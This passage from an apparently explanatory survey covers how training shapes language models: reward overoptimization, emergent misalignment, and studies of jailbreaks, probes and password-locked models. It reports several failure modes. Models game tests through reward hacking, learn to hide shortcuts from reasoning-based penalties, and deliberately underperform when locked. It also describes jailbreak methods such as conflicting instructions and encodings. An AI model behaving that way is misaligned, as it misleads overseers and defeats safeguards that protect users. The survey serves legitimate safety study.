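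Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the true reward for up to 60,000. Results for single questions are much less regular than the averages. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer that a small reward model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward than the sponge but a lower true reward. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher true reward than the sponge.

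More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found an explicit law for reward-model size but not for the amount of data.

Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one did. Its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The larger model gained less from training because it started from a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Bayesian view of RLHF, in which a larger model provides a better prior.

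This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can. The reward treated as true was another model's score, so the experiment leaves out errors people make, such as choosing an answer that only looks right.

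A KL penalty did not help in this setting. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty, so developers could have got the same result by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on the training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods of the same kind as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward. These preferences followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length, so larger models seem better able to learn what people liked about an answer beyond its length.

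### Whether pretraining resists later change

Even if fine-tuning produces the right behaviour, later training may undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data. A compressor with limited capacity does best overall by favouring the largest dataset, and there is far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data.

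They compare the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to springs joined end to end. A larger dataset is a stiffer spring, and further training on other data is a pull that stretches each spring in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If a model saw 3 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3 million in fine-tuning, a little further training should disturb the fine-tuned behaviour about a million times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

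The experiments are more important than the theorem behind this, because the theorem assumes that the model learned all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The fine-tuning data comes last, which could give it more influence than its size suggests.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. They take this as evidence that models resist fine-tuning. However, the two directions also used different texts, so the lower loss could simply mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

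In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models rebound towards their pretrained behaviour. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but deteriorated faster once training on unsafe or negative examples began, and ended up worse. The deterioration slowed after the initial drop, possibly because the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour.

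The rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Among copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, those trained on more tokens showed the same pattern. If this trend held for much larger models, their good behaviour would be easier to undo.

A simpler explanation is that larger models learn faster from any examples, including bad ones. The two explanations are hard to tell apart here because the bad examples pushed the models towards unsafe text, as a return to pretrained behaviour would. One way to separate them would be to train models towards a third behaviour, absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning, and see whether unsafe answers still came back. Ji and colleagues leave open how elasticity changes with the number of parameters. *Continual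 Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended their framework to individual training examples.

Long pretraining may also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, gave the same fine-tuning to copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It was no better than a copy with half as much pretraining.

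Their explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive as pretraining goes on, so the same change to its parameters does more damage. They tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. At first the benefit of further pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage exceeded the benefit. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

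The OLMo copies came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. The small models did not have this problem, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero every time, and the effect remained.

The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be because the model was trained on far less text for its size. The problem appeared in the smaller model at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for the larger one. If this ratio determines the risk, which the experiments don't establish, the risk is greatest for small models with very long pretraining, and adding parameters would reduce it.

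Ji and colleagues argue that pretrained behaviour is robust and comes back, while Springer and colleagues argue that pretrained abilities are fragile and that fine-tuning damages them. Both failures could occur in one model, since a tendency to produce unsafe text might survive changes that harm the model's reasoning. The two groups agree that more pretraining text can make fine-tuning harder, but they disagree about the effect of model size. Neither tested models large enough to settle what happens in today's biggest systems.

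### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the intended task and change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that had a security flaw and no comment. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave what the researchers call misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, such as recommending a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

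Training on insecure code did not cause the broad change when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a class on security. The change also did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the examples imply.

An invented calculation shows why a model might learn a character from examples meant to teach a task. Suppose a model can continue a text as a careful assistant or as a malicious one, and starts with odds of 1 to 999 for the malicious one. If each answer containing insecure code is twice as likely to come from a malicious assistant, ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, making the two about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code, a careful assistant would write it too, so the odds would not change. Real training does not update probabilities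 this neatly.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution, in which the model behaves badly everywhere, is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict that models would generalise this way.

Stronger models seem more likely to become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that weaker recent models gave almost no misaligned answers, while GPT-4o gave them about 20% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so this is a trend with ability and not necessarily with parameter count. Part of the trend may also come from how the models were tested. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, which is closer to the training examples, the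 rate rose in every model, including some that had seemed unaffected. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code also lowered alignment scores in two large open models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 397 billion.

The effect does not require a model to have been trained as an assistant first. Betley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the insecure code, and it also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. They had to place each question inside a small web program, because the model answered everything with code. In that setting, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the version that had already been fine-tuned, though they tested only one pair of models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations before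 the narrow training could partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

These results complicate the claim that fine-tuning selects which tendencies a model shows. The developers chose one tendency, but the model also acquired several others that pretraining had probably associated with it. More capable models generalise more broadly from the same examples, which would explain both why RLHF helped Anthropic's large models most and why a few thousand bad examples harmed GPT-4.1 so much.

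In a Qwen model, the insecure version began to give more misaligned answers than the secure one after about 40 training steps, while its skill at the coding task was still improving. Stopping training early enough to prevent the broad change would therefore also have limited that skill.

### Training that rewards the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach a model bad habits. A model rewarded for passing automatic tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to do this can lead to broader misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates such an effect in a simple open-source environment that makes reward hacking easy. Over four or five training runs in each condition, models that learned to hack also became more misaligned on other tests.

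Two remedies worked. One was making the tests harder to fool, and the other was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. When exploiting the tests is allowed, doing so implies less about the character of whoever does it, as with the class on security.

The researchers tried a third remedy, training the models on artificial documents meant to break the link between reward hacking and misalignment. When questioned, the models responded as if they had accepted the new belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. Similar documents did influence what models learned when the documents introduced a new association and didn't have to override an old one. This is better evidence than the rebound experiments that earlier learning can resist later training, because the documents changed the models' stated beliefs without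 changing how the models generalised.

Reward hacking may become harder to prevent as models improve. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which exploits learned in one task carried over to new tasks and to other models, and became more frequent as models became more capable. Again, the experiments compare models by capability, so they don't isolate the effect of adding parameters. The result differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger model exploited a reward model no more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues' two models had similar training and could only choose their words, whereas a model that writes and runs code has many more ways to cheat.

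Penalising bad behaviour can also go wrong if the penalty depends on what a model writes. For example, if developers try to discourage shortcuts by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions one, the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how this could happen. In the invented example below, an honest attempt gets a reward of 0.6 and a shortcut gets 1, because shortcuts pass the tests more often. The penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 1, and the KL penalty's β is 0.5.

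| Behaviour | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 50% | 31% | 59% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 40% | 55% | 14% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10% | 14% | 26% |

Compared with training without the penalty, shortcuts that the model admits in its written reasoning fall by about three quarters, but all shortcuts, admitted or hidden, fall by only about two fifths. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by not mentioning its shortcuts, and hiding them earns more reward. A developer who judged the training by the written reasoning would greatly overestimate how well it had worked.

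## Jailbreak studies as evidence of retained knowledge

Training a model to refuse a question might erase the answer from the model's parameters, or it might leave the answer there and make the model unlikely to give it. The common summary implies the second. Jailbreaks can test this. If a model refuses a question in one context but answers it correctly in another, with the same parameters, the refusal training did not erase the answer.

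Most jailbreak research aims to find out how easily someone could misuse a model, rather than what knowledge the model has retained. Researchers have often counted an attack as successful whenever the model stopped refusing, which alone is not evidence that the model knows the answer.

### What a correct answer proves

The cooking model's menu of produce from Canberra's markets is good evidence that it knew Australia's capital all along, provided that three conditions hold.

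A jailbroken answer has to be correct to be evidence of retained knowledge. A menu from Sydney's markets would have shown that the refusal was easy to bypass, but not that the model knew Australia's capital.

The answer also must not have come from the prompt. If the user had mentioned Canberra earlier, the model could have copied it. The same problem arises if the model can search the web, or if an attack includes solved examples that overlap with the test questions.

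Finally, researchers have to rule out guessing. On a question with four options, a model with no knowledge is right 25% of the time. If researchers try eight attacks and count the question as answered when any of them gets it right, guessing succeeds 90% of the time. They therefore need many questions, and an accuracy for each attack that is clearly better than chance.

An attack that retrains the model needs a separate argument, because retraining changes the parameters and could teach the model the answer.

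### Why refusals fail in some contexts

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks, the first of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The model must then either answer a harmful request or disobey an instruction that looks harmless. One attack of this kind got GPT-4 to answer 25% of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions that created the conflict, GPT-4 answered none.

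The second cause is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. When the researchers wrote the harmful requests in a text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither problem. A larger model trained on InstructGPT's objective faces the same conflict, because the KL penalty and the training on ordinary text still compete with safety. It also understands more kinds of input, and its refusals may not extend to all of them unless developers broaden the safety training too. However, role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the more capable GPT-4.

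At least one of Wei and colleagues' attacks worked on each of the 32 requests, for GPT-4 and for Anthropic's Claude v1.3. This is strong evidence that refusals depend on context, as in the theoretical example where a pasted quiz brought back a suppressed answer. It is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because the researchers checked only whether answers were on topic. They thought the answers were often accurate, but did not measure this.

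*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis, but notes that researchers still don't fully understand why particular attacks work.

The prediction about scale has held up fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the knowledge scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

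That comparison doesn't isolate size, because the models also had different safety training. If the developers of the most capable models had neglected safety training, for example, that could have hidden a benefit of scale. The result does show that buyers can't assume a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

### How useful the answers are

An attack that stops a model from refusing can still produce a worthless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

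They then built a better test with 313 questions that the major developers' models refuse, each with an answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. Another language model grades the responses. A refusal scores 0, and any other response gets the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is.

To check the grader, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses. A common older method counts any response without typical refusal phrases as a success. On the same scale, it overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the new grader.

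Souly and colleagues used the StrongREJECT benchmark to test 37 attacks on three models. Against GPT-4o, only two attacks scored above 0.5 on average. But when they picked the best attack for each question, GPT-4o's average rose to 0.95. This figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of 37 scores favours answers that the grader overrated. Even so, GPT-4o could apparently give a detailed answer to nearly every question it had been refusing, though most attacks failed to elicit it.

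A low score could mean that the model was still partly unwilling to answer or that the attack had made it less able to answer well. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to measure ability alone. In the first, they used the attacks on Dolphin, an open model that was already willing to answer because its developers had removed its safety training. In the second, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU with the attacks applied. In both, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most. An attack that disguises a question heavily enough to avoid a refusal probably also makes the question harder to understand.

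These results explain why many reported jailbreak successes were of little use to an attacker. They are weaker evidence about whether a model has retained knowledge, because a specific and convincing answer can be false, as happened with the models that imitated ChatGPT.

### Models trained to refuse harmless questions

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided having to judge dangerous answers by making models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems, some harder competition problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. All have known answers, and the researchers could measure how well each model did before it learned to refuse.

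They produced the refusals in three ways:

- They instructed Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters not to answer questions on the subject.
- They fine-tuned the two smaller models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples of refusals.
- They reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse.

The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused 95.5% of the mathematics problems, and Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded ones. The researchers then tried eight kinds of attack and measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

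jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not count as mistakes. This can mislead if the answered questions were easier than the rest, which may have happened with one attack that got answers to fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions.

With no attack and no instruction to refuse, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of the school problems. When it had an instruction to refuse and an attack got round that instruction by having another model rewrite the question, its accuracy on the problems it answered fell by 91%, to about 8%. Adding a second instruction that told it to answer, instead of rewriting the question, did not reduce its accuracy.

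An instruction in the prompt doesn't change any of the model's parameters, so the model must still have had the ability to solve the problems. The attack therefore caused the 91% loss. This is the clearest evidence that a poor answer after a jailbreak doesn't mean the model has lost the knowledge.

The fine-tuned models are a more direct test of whether refusal training erases knowledge. Learning to refuse mathematics did not damage the 8-billion-parameter model's other knowledge, as it scored 84.6% on questions about the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before. Some attacks again lowered accuracy on the refused subject, but retraining the models on ordinary questions and answers restored it. The retraining could have taught the models something, so this result alone does not prove that they kept the knowledge throughout.

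Claude's parameters did not change, and two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems. No attack reduced its accuracy by more than 26% compared with its accuracy on problems reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions. In one answer, it explained its reasoning in full but misapplied a worker's pay rises, and gave a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. Claude's safety training had never targeted arithmetic, so it is unsurprising that the ability survived, but the experiment confirms that a commercial model can refuse a problem it is able to solve.

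Larger models had more knowledge to begin with, since original accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 69.5% at 8 billion parameters to 82.8% at 405 billion. However, they did not lose a smaller share of their accuracy.

Those questions had four options each, so lucky guesses affect how to interpret the jailbreak tax. The next table uses the 70-billion-parameter model's original accuracy of 79.2% and invented results after a jailbreak. The last column assumes that a model chooses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer.

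| Accuracy after the jailbreak | Jailbreak tax | Share of answers the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0% | 72% |
| 60% | 24% | 47% |
| 40% | 49% | 20% |
| 25% | 68% | 0% |

A tax of 68% on these multiple-choice questions would leave no evidence of knowledge, because the model could score about as well by guessing. A model that still solves 8% of the mathematics problems is probably not guessing, because it has to produce the right number without any options to choose from.

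This design is a better test of retained knowledge than Souly and colleagues' because it checks responses against known answers and compares each model before and after refusal training. Its weakness is that the refusal training was brief. Commercial safety training is longer and more varied, and could in principle erase more knowledge.

Evidence on dangerous subjects in finished products is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

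### How robust current systems are

In 2024, AISI reported that every model it tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Jailbreaks have since become much harder to find for some systems. When AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second.

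Safeguards against jailbreaks have improved more for some subjects and models than for others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four models on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000.

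These figures describe whole systems, which usually include filters as well as a fine-tuned model. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and can block either. Two systems can resist attacks equally well even if their models behave very differently, as in this invented example.

| System | Attacks that the model answers | Answers that the filter blocks | Attacks that succeed |
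|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | 0.5% |
| B | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the resistance to jailbreaks in system A and none of it in system B, but an outside tester who sees only the last column can't tell the two systems apart. Published rankings can also mix resistance from fine-tuning with resistance from filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models without filters.

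In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI lists trained refusals separately from its filters and credits the improvement to new training techniques. Wei and colleagues had suggested that fully resolving the conflict between objectives might require developers to build human values into pretraining. Fine-tuning has evidently blocked many more jailbreaks without that, though not all of them.

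The improvement in refusals did not come from a lack of ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. If AISI's versions differed from the public ones only in their filters, the parameters that produce the refusals also contain the skill.

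Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters. AISI adds that basic techniques can also cheaply remove the model's refusals. That would be surprising if refusal training had erased the knowledge needed to answer the refused requests.

### What success, failure and degraded answers imply

A single attack that reliably produces correct answers without supplying them shows that a model has the knowledge, even if a hundred other attacks fail. The most successful attack is therefore the best evidence of what the model knows, and its accuracy gives a minimum for that knowledge. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the attacks people are likely to use.

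Degraded answers are harder to interpret, because refusal training may have removed some of the knowledge, the attack may have impaired the model, or the model may still be partly refusing. Researchers can test whether the attack is responsible by using it on harmless questions, as Souly and colleagues did. If accuracy falls as much on those questions, the poor answers are not evidence that refusal training removed any knowledge.

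A failed jailbreak is the weakest evidence, and it becomes weaker as safeguards improve. Suppose researchers are 90% sure that a model knows something. If its safeguards are poor and a jailbreak would reveal the knowledge 90% of the time, one failure should reduce their confidence to 47%. If its safeguards are strong and a jailbreak would work only 5% of the time, one failure should reduce it only to 89.5%. Repeated failures add little if they have the same cause, such as a filter that blocks every answer on the subject. The model may also never have learned the information, because its developers left it out of the pretraining data. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to examine the model's activations or retrain it.

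## Probes, retraining and removal: tests for knowledge a model does not state

A failed jailbreak doesn't show whether a model lacks an answer or just doesn't output it. Researchers who have the model's parameters can also read the numbers it computes while processing a question, or train it a little more and test what it can then do. Both methods can reveal knowledge that no prompt brought out, but they can also give false positives, because a classifier that reads the numbers may compute the answer itself, and extra training may teach the model something new.

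### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, and the next layer starts from those numbers. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text from these activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged.

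Researchers could test whether a model knows the capital of Australia by showing it sentences about the capitals of other countries, half of them false, and training a probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones. They would then test the probe on sentences that name Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. The training examples have to leave Australia out, or the probe could learn the answer from the labels.

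Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to compare what models encode with what they state. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge of that question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

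The next table shows a real case from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. The question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that has the same number as a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct | Chance of writing it | Chance of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
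| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in three pairs by the model's probability of writing it, in five by the model's probability of judging it true, and in all eight by the probe's score.

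Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model, used another model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They had trained the probe on other questions, most of which the model could answer.

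The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average it did 40% better than the best external score, so if that score ranked the correct answer higher in half of the pairs, the probe would do so in 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the model failed to write the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Counting successes over many attempts, as the reinforcement learning experiments did, would miss this knowledge.

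Knowledge in this sense is closer to recognition than to recall. Someone who can pick a name out of a list may be unable to produce it unaided, without hiding anything. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the model had always written the correct answer at least once. All three models had already been fine-tuned, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the gap or the base models had it too. It also shows little about the effect of size, because the three models are nearly the same size.

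### Equally safe models that differ inside

Researchers can also read activations by translating them into the words they most resemble in the model's vocabulary. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DANGERLENS* to test whether models that refuse equally often can still differ internally. They trained one copy each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 safe answers. They trained a second copy of each model on harmful answers to the same prompts, then on the same safe answers. On 320 harmful requests, both sets of copies had average compliance rates between 0% and 0.4%.

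The researchers then read the 20 closest words at several points in each refusal, and a language model counted how many named a harmful goal or a means to one. Copies with the harmful history had slightly more such words on average, about 0.07 more out of 20 in the smallest and largest models and 0.11 more in the middle one. In the largest model, the difference was reversed for two of the eight kinds of harm.

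The two histories also led to different results when the researchers trained the copies on harmful answers again. The next table shows how often each copy complied with harmful requests after 200 such examples.

| Parameters | Safe training only | Harmful, then safe training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% |

Copies with the harmful history lost their safe behaviour sooner, but in the largest model the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs, and in the middle one it had disappeared after 800 examples. Model size had a clearer effect. Training on the same 200 examples undid far more of the safe behaviour in the larger models. Ji and colleagues had found the same pattern in Qwen models of the same sizes.

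The experiment shows that two models can pass the same safety test and still respond differently to later training. It is weaker evidence about knowledge from pretraining, because both copies of each model had the same pretraining. The extra words may be traces of the harmful examples, and Yang and colleagues did not show that those words caused the later difference in behaviour.

### Information that the model does not use

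A probe can find information that the model does not use. Activations encode much of the input text, so a probe trained on enough labelled examples may learn to solve a problem that the language model never solves.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, tested for this with engineering sketches written out as text. The task was to identify which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two elements of a sketch. They used eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Scores range from 0 to 1 and give each relation equal weight, and guessing scores about 0.125.

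Probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. One model gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. The researchers also trained probes on untrained copies of the models, whose parameters were still random, and those probes scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Pretraining had therefore added only about 0.2 to the probes' scores. It added about 0.05 on a second task, which concerned the sketch as a whole.

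The researchers also tried to control the answers directly by shifting the activations in the direction that separates "no relation" from "parallel". The models switched to the intended answer at most 7% of the time, and random shifts did about as well, so being able to read the information from the activations did not let the researchers control the models' behaviour.

Across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's score rose only from 0.68 to 0.71. The models' own answers scored below 0.10 at the three smaller sizes and 0.26 at the largest. On this task, the largest model seems to have encoded the information about as well as the smaller ones but stated it better, though the result covers only one family of models and one kind of question.

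The objection applies less to *Inside-Out*. A probe can calculate the relation between two lines from their coordinates, which are in the prompt. But a question about someone's spouse does not normally contain the answer, and the probe's training examples excluded the tested facts, so the information most likely came from the model's parameters. The Volvo question is weaker evidence because it contains the name "Volvo". Even so, neither study shows that the information influenced what the model wrote.

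### Models with a known secret

When a method finds nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. Some have therefore built models in which they planted a secret.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The models' performance with the password showed that they still had the ability. The researchers then fine-tuned them without the password to see how much of the ability would return.

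On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good worked example was often enough to restore most of the locked ability. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

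Elicitation was less reliable without good examples. Worked solutions from a weaker model restored only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability using only feedback on whether each answer was right, but it did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever succeeded. When the locked model wrote random tokens, reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reinforce. An evaluator testing for an ability beyond human skill has no good examples to train the model on, so a hidden ability of that kind would be the easiest to miss.

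In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) hid facts instead of abilities. They trained one model to give advice that always suited a user of a particular sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. They trained another to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and a third to follow coded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model acted as auditor, trying to guess each secret with or without information from the trained model's activations.

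On ordinary prompts, the activations improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. Activations from the model before it was trained on the secret gave almost no help, so the signal came from the secret. The activations helped less on direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations. Methods that used only text worked better. The best one had the model continue a partly written reply, and with it the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret. A model's output can therefore be a better source than its activations, even after the model has been trained to keep a secret.

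Planted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a narrow set of examples can shift a model's activations towards the secret even when the conversation is about something else. This made reading the activations look unrealistically effective in an earlier version of the secrets experiment. Cywiński and colleagues corrected the problem by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. Abilities hidden late in training may also be easier to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained toy models with the password rule from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the rule through fine-tuning. Their larger models were also imperfect stand-ins because they had just practised the hidden ability, which probably made it easier to recover.

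### Small changes over intact abilities

If fine-tuning had destroyed an ability, a single worked example could hardly restore it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside very small models to see what fine-tuning does change, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a model mainly to count the letter a in strings, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In the fine-tuning strings, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

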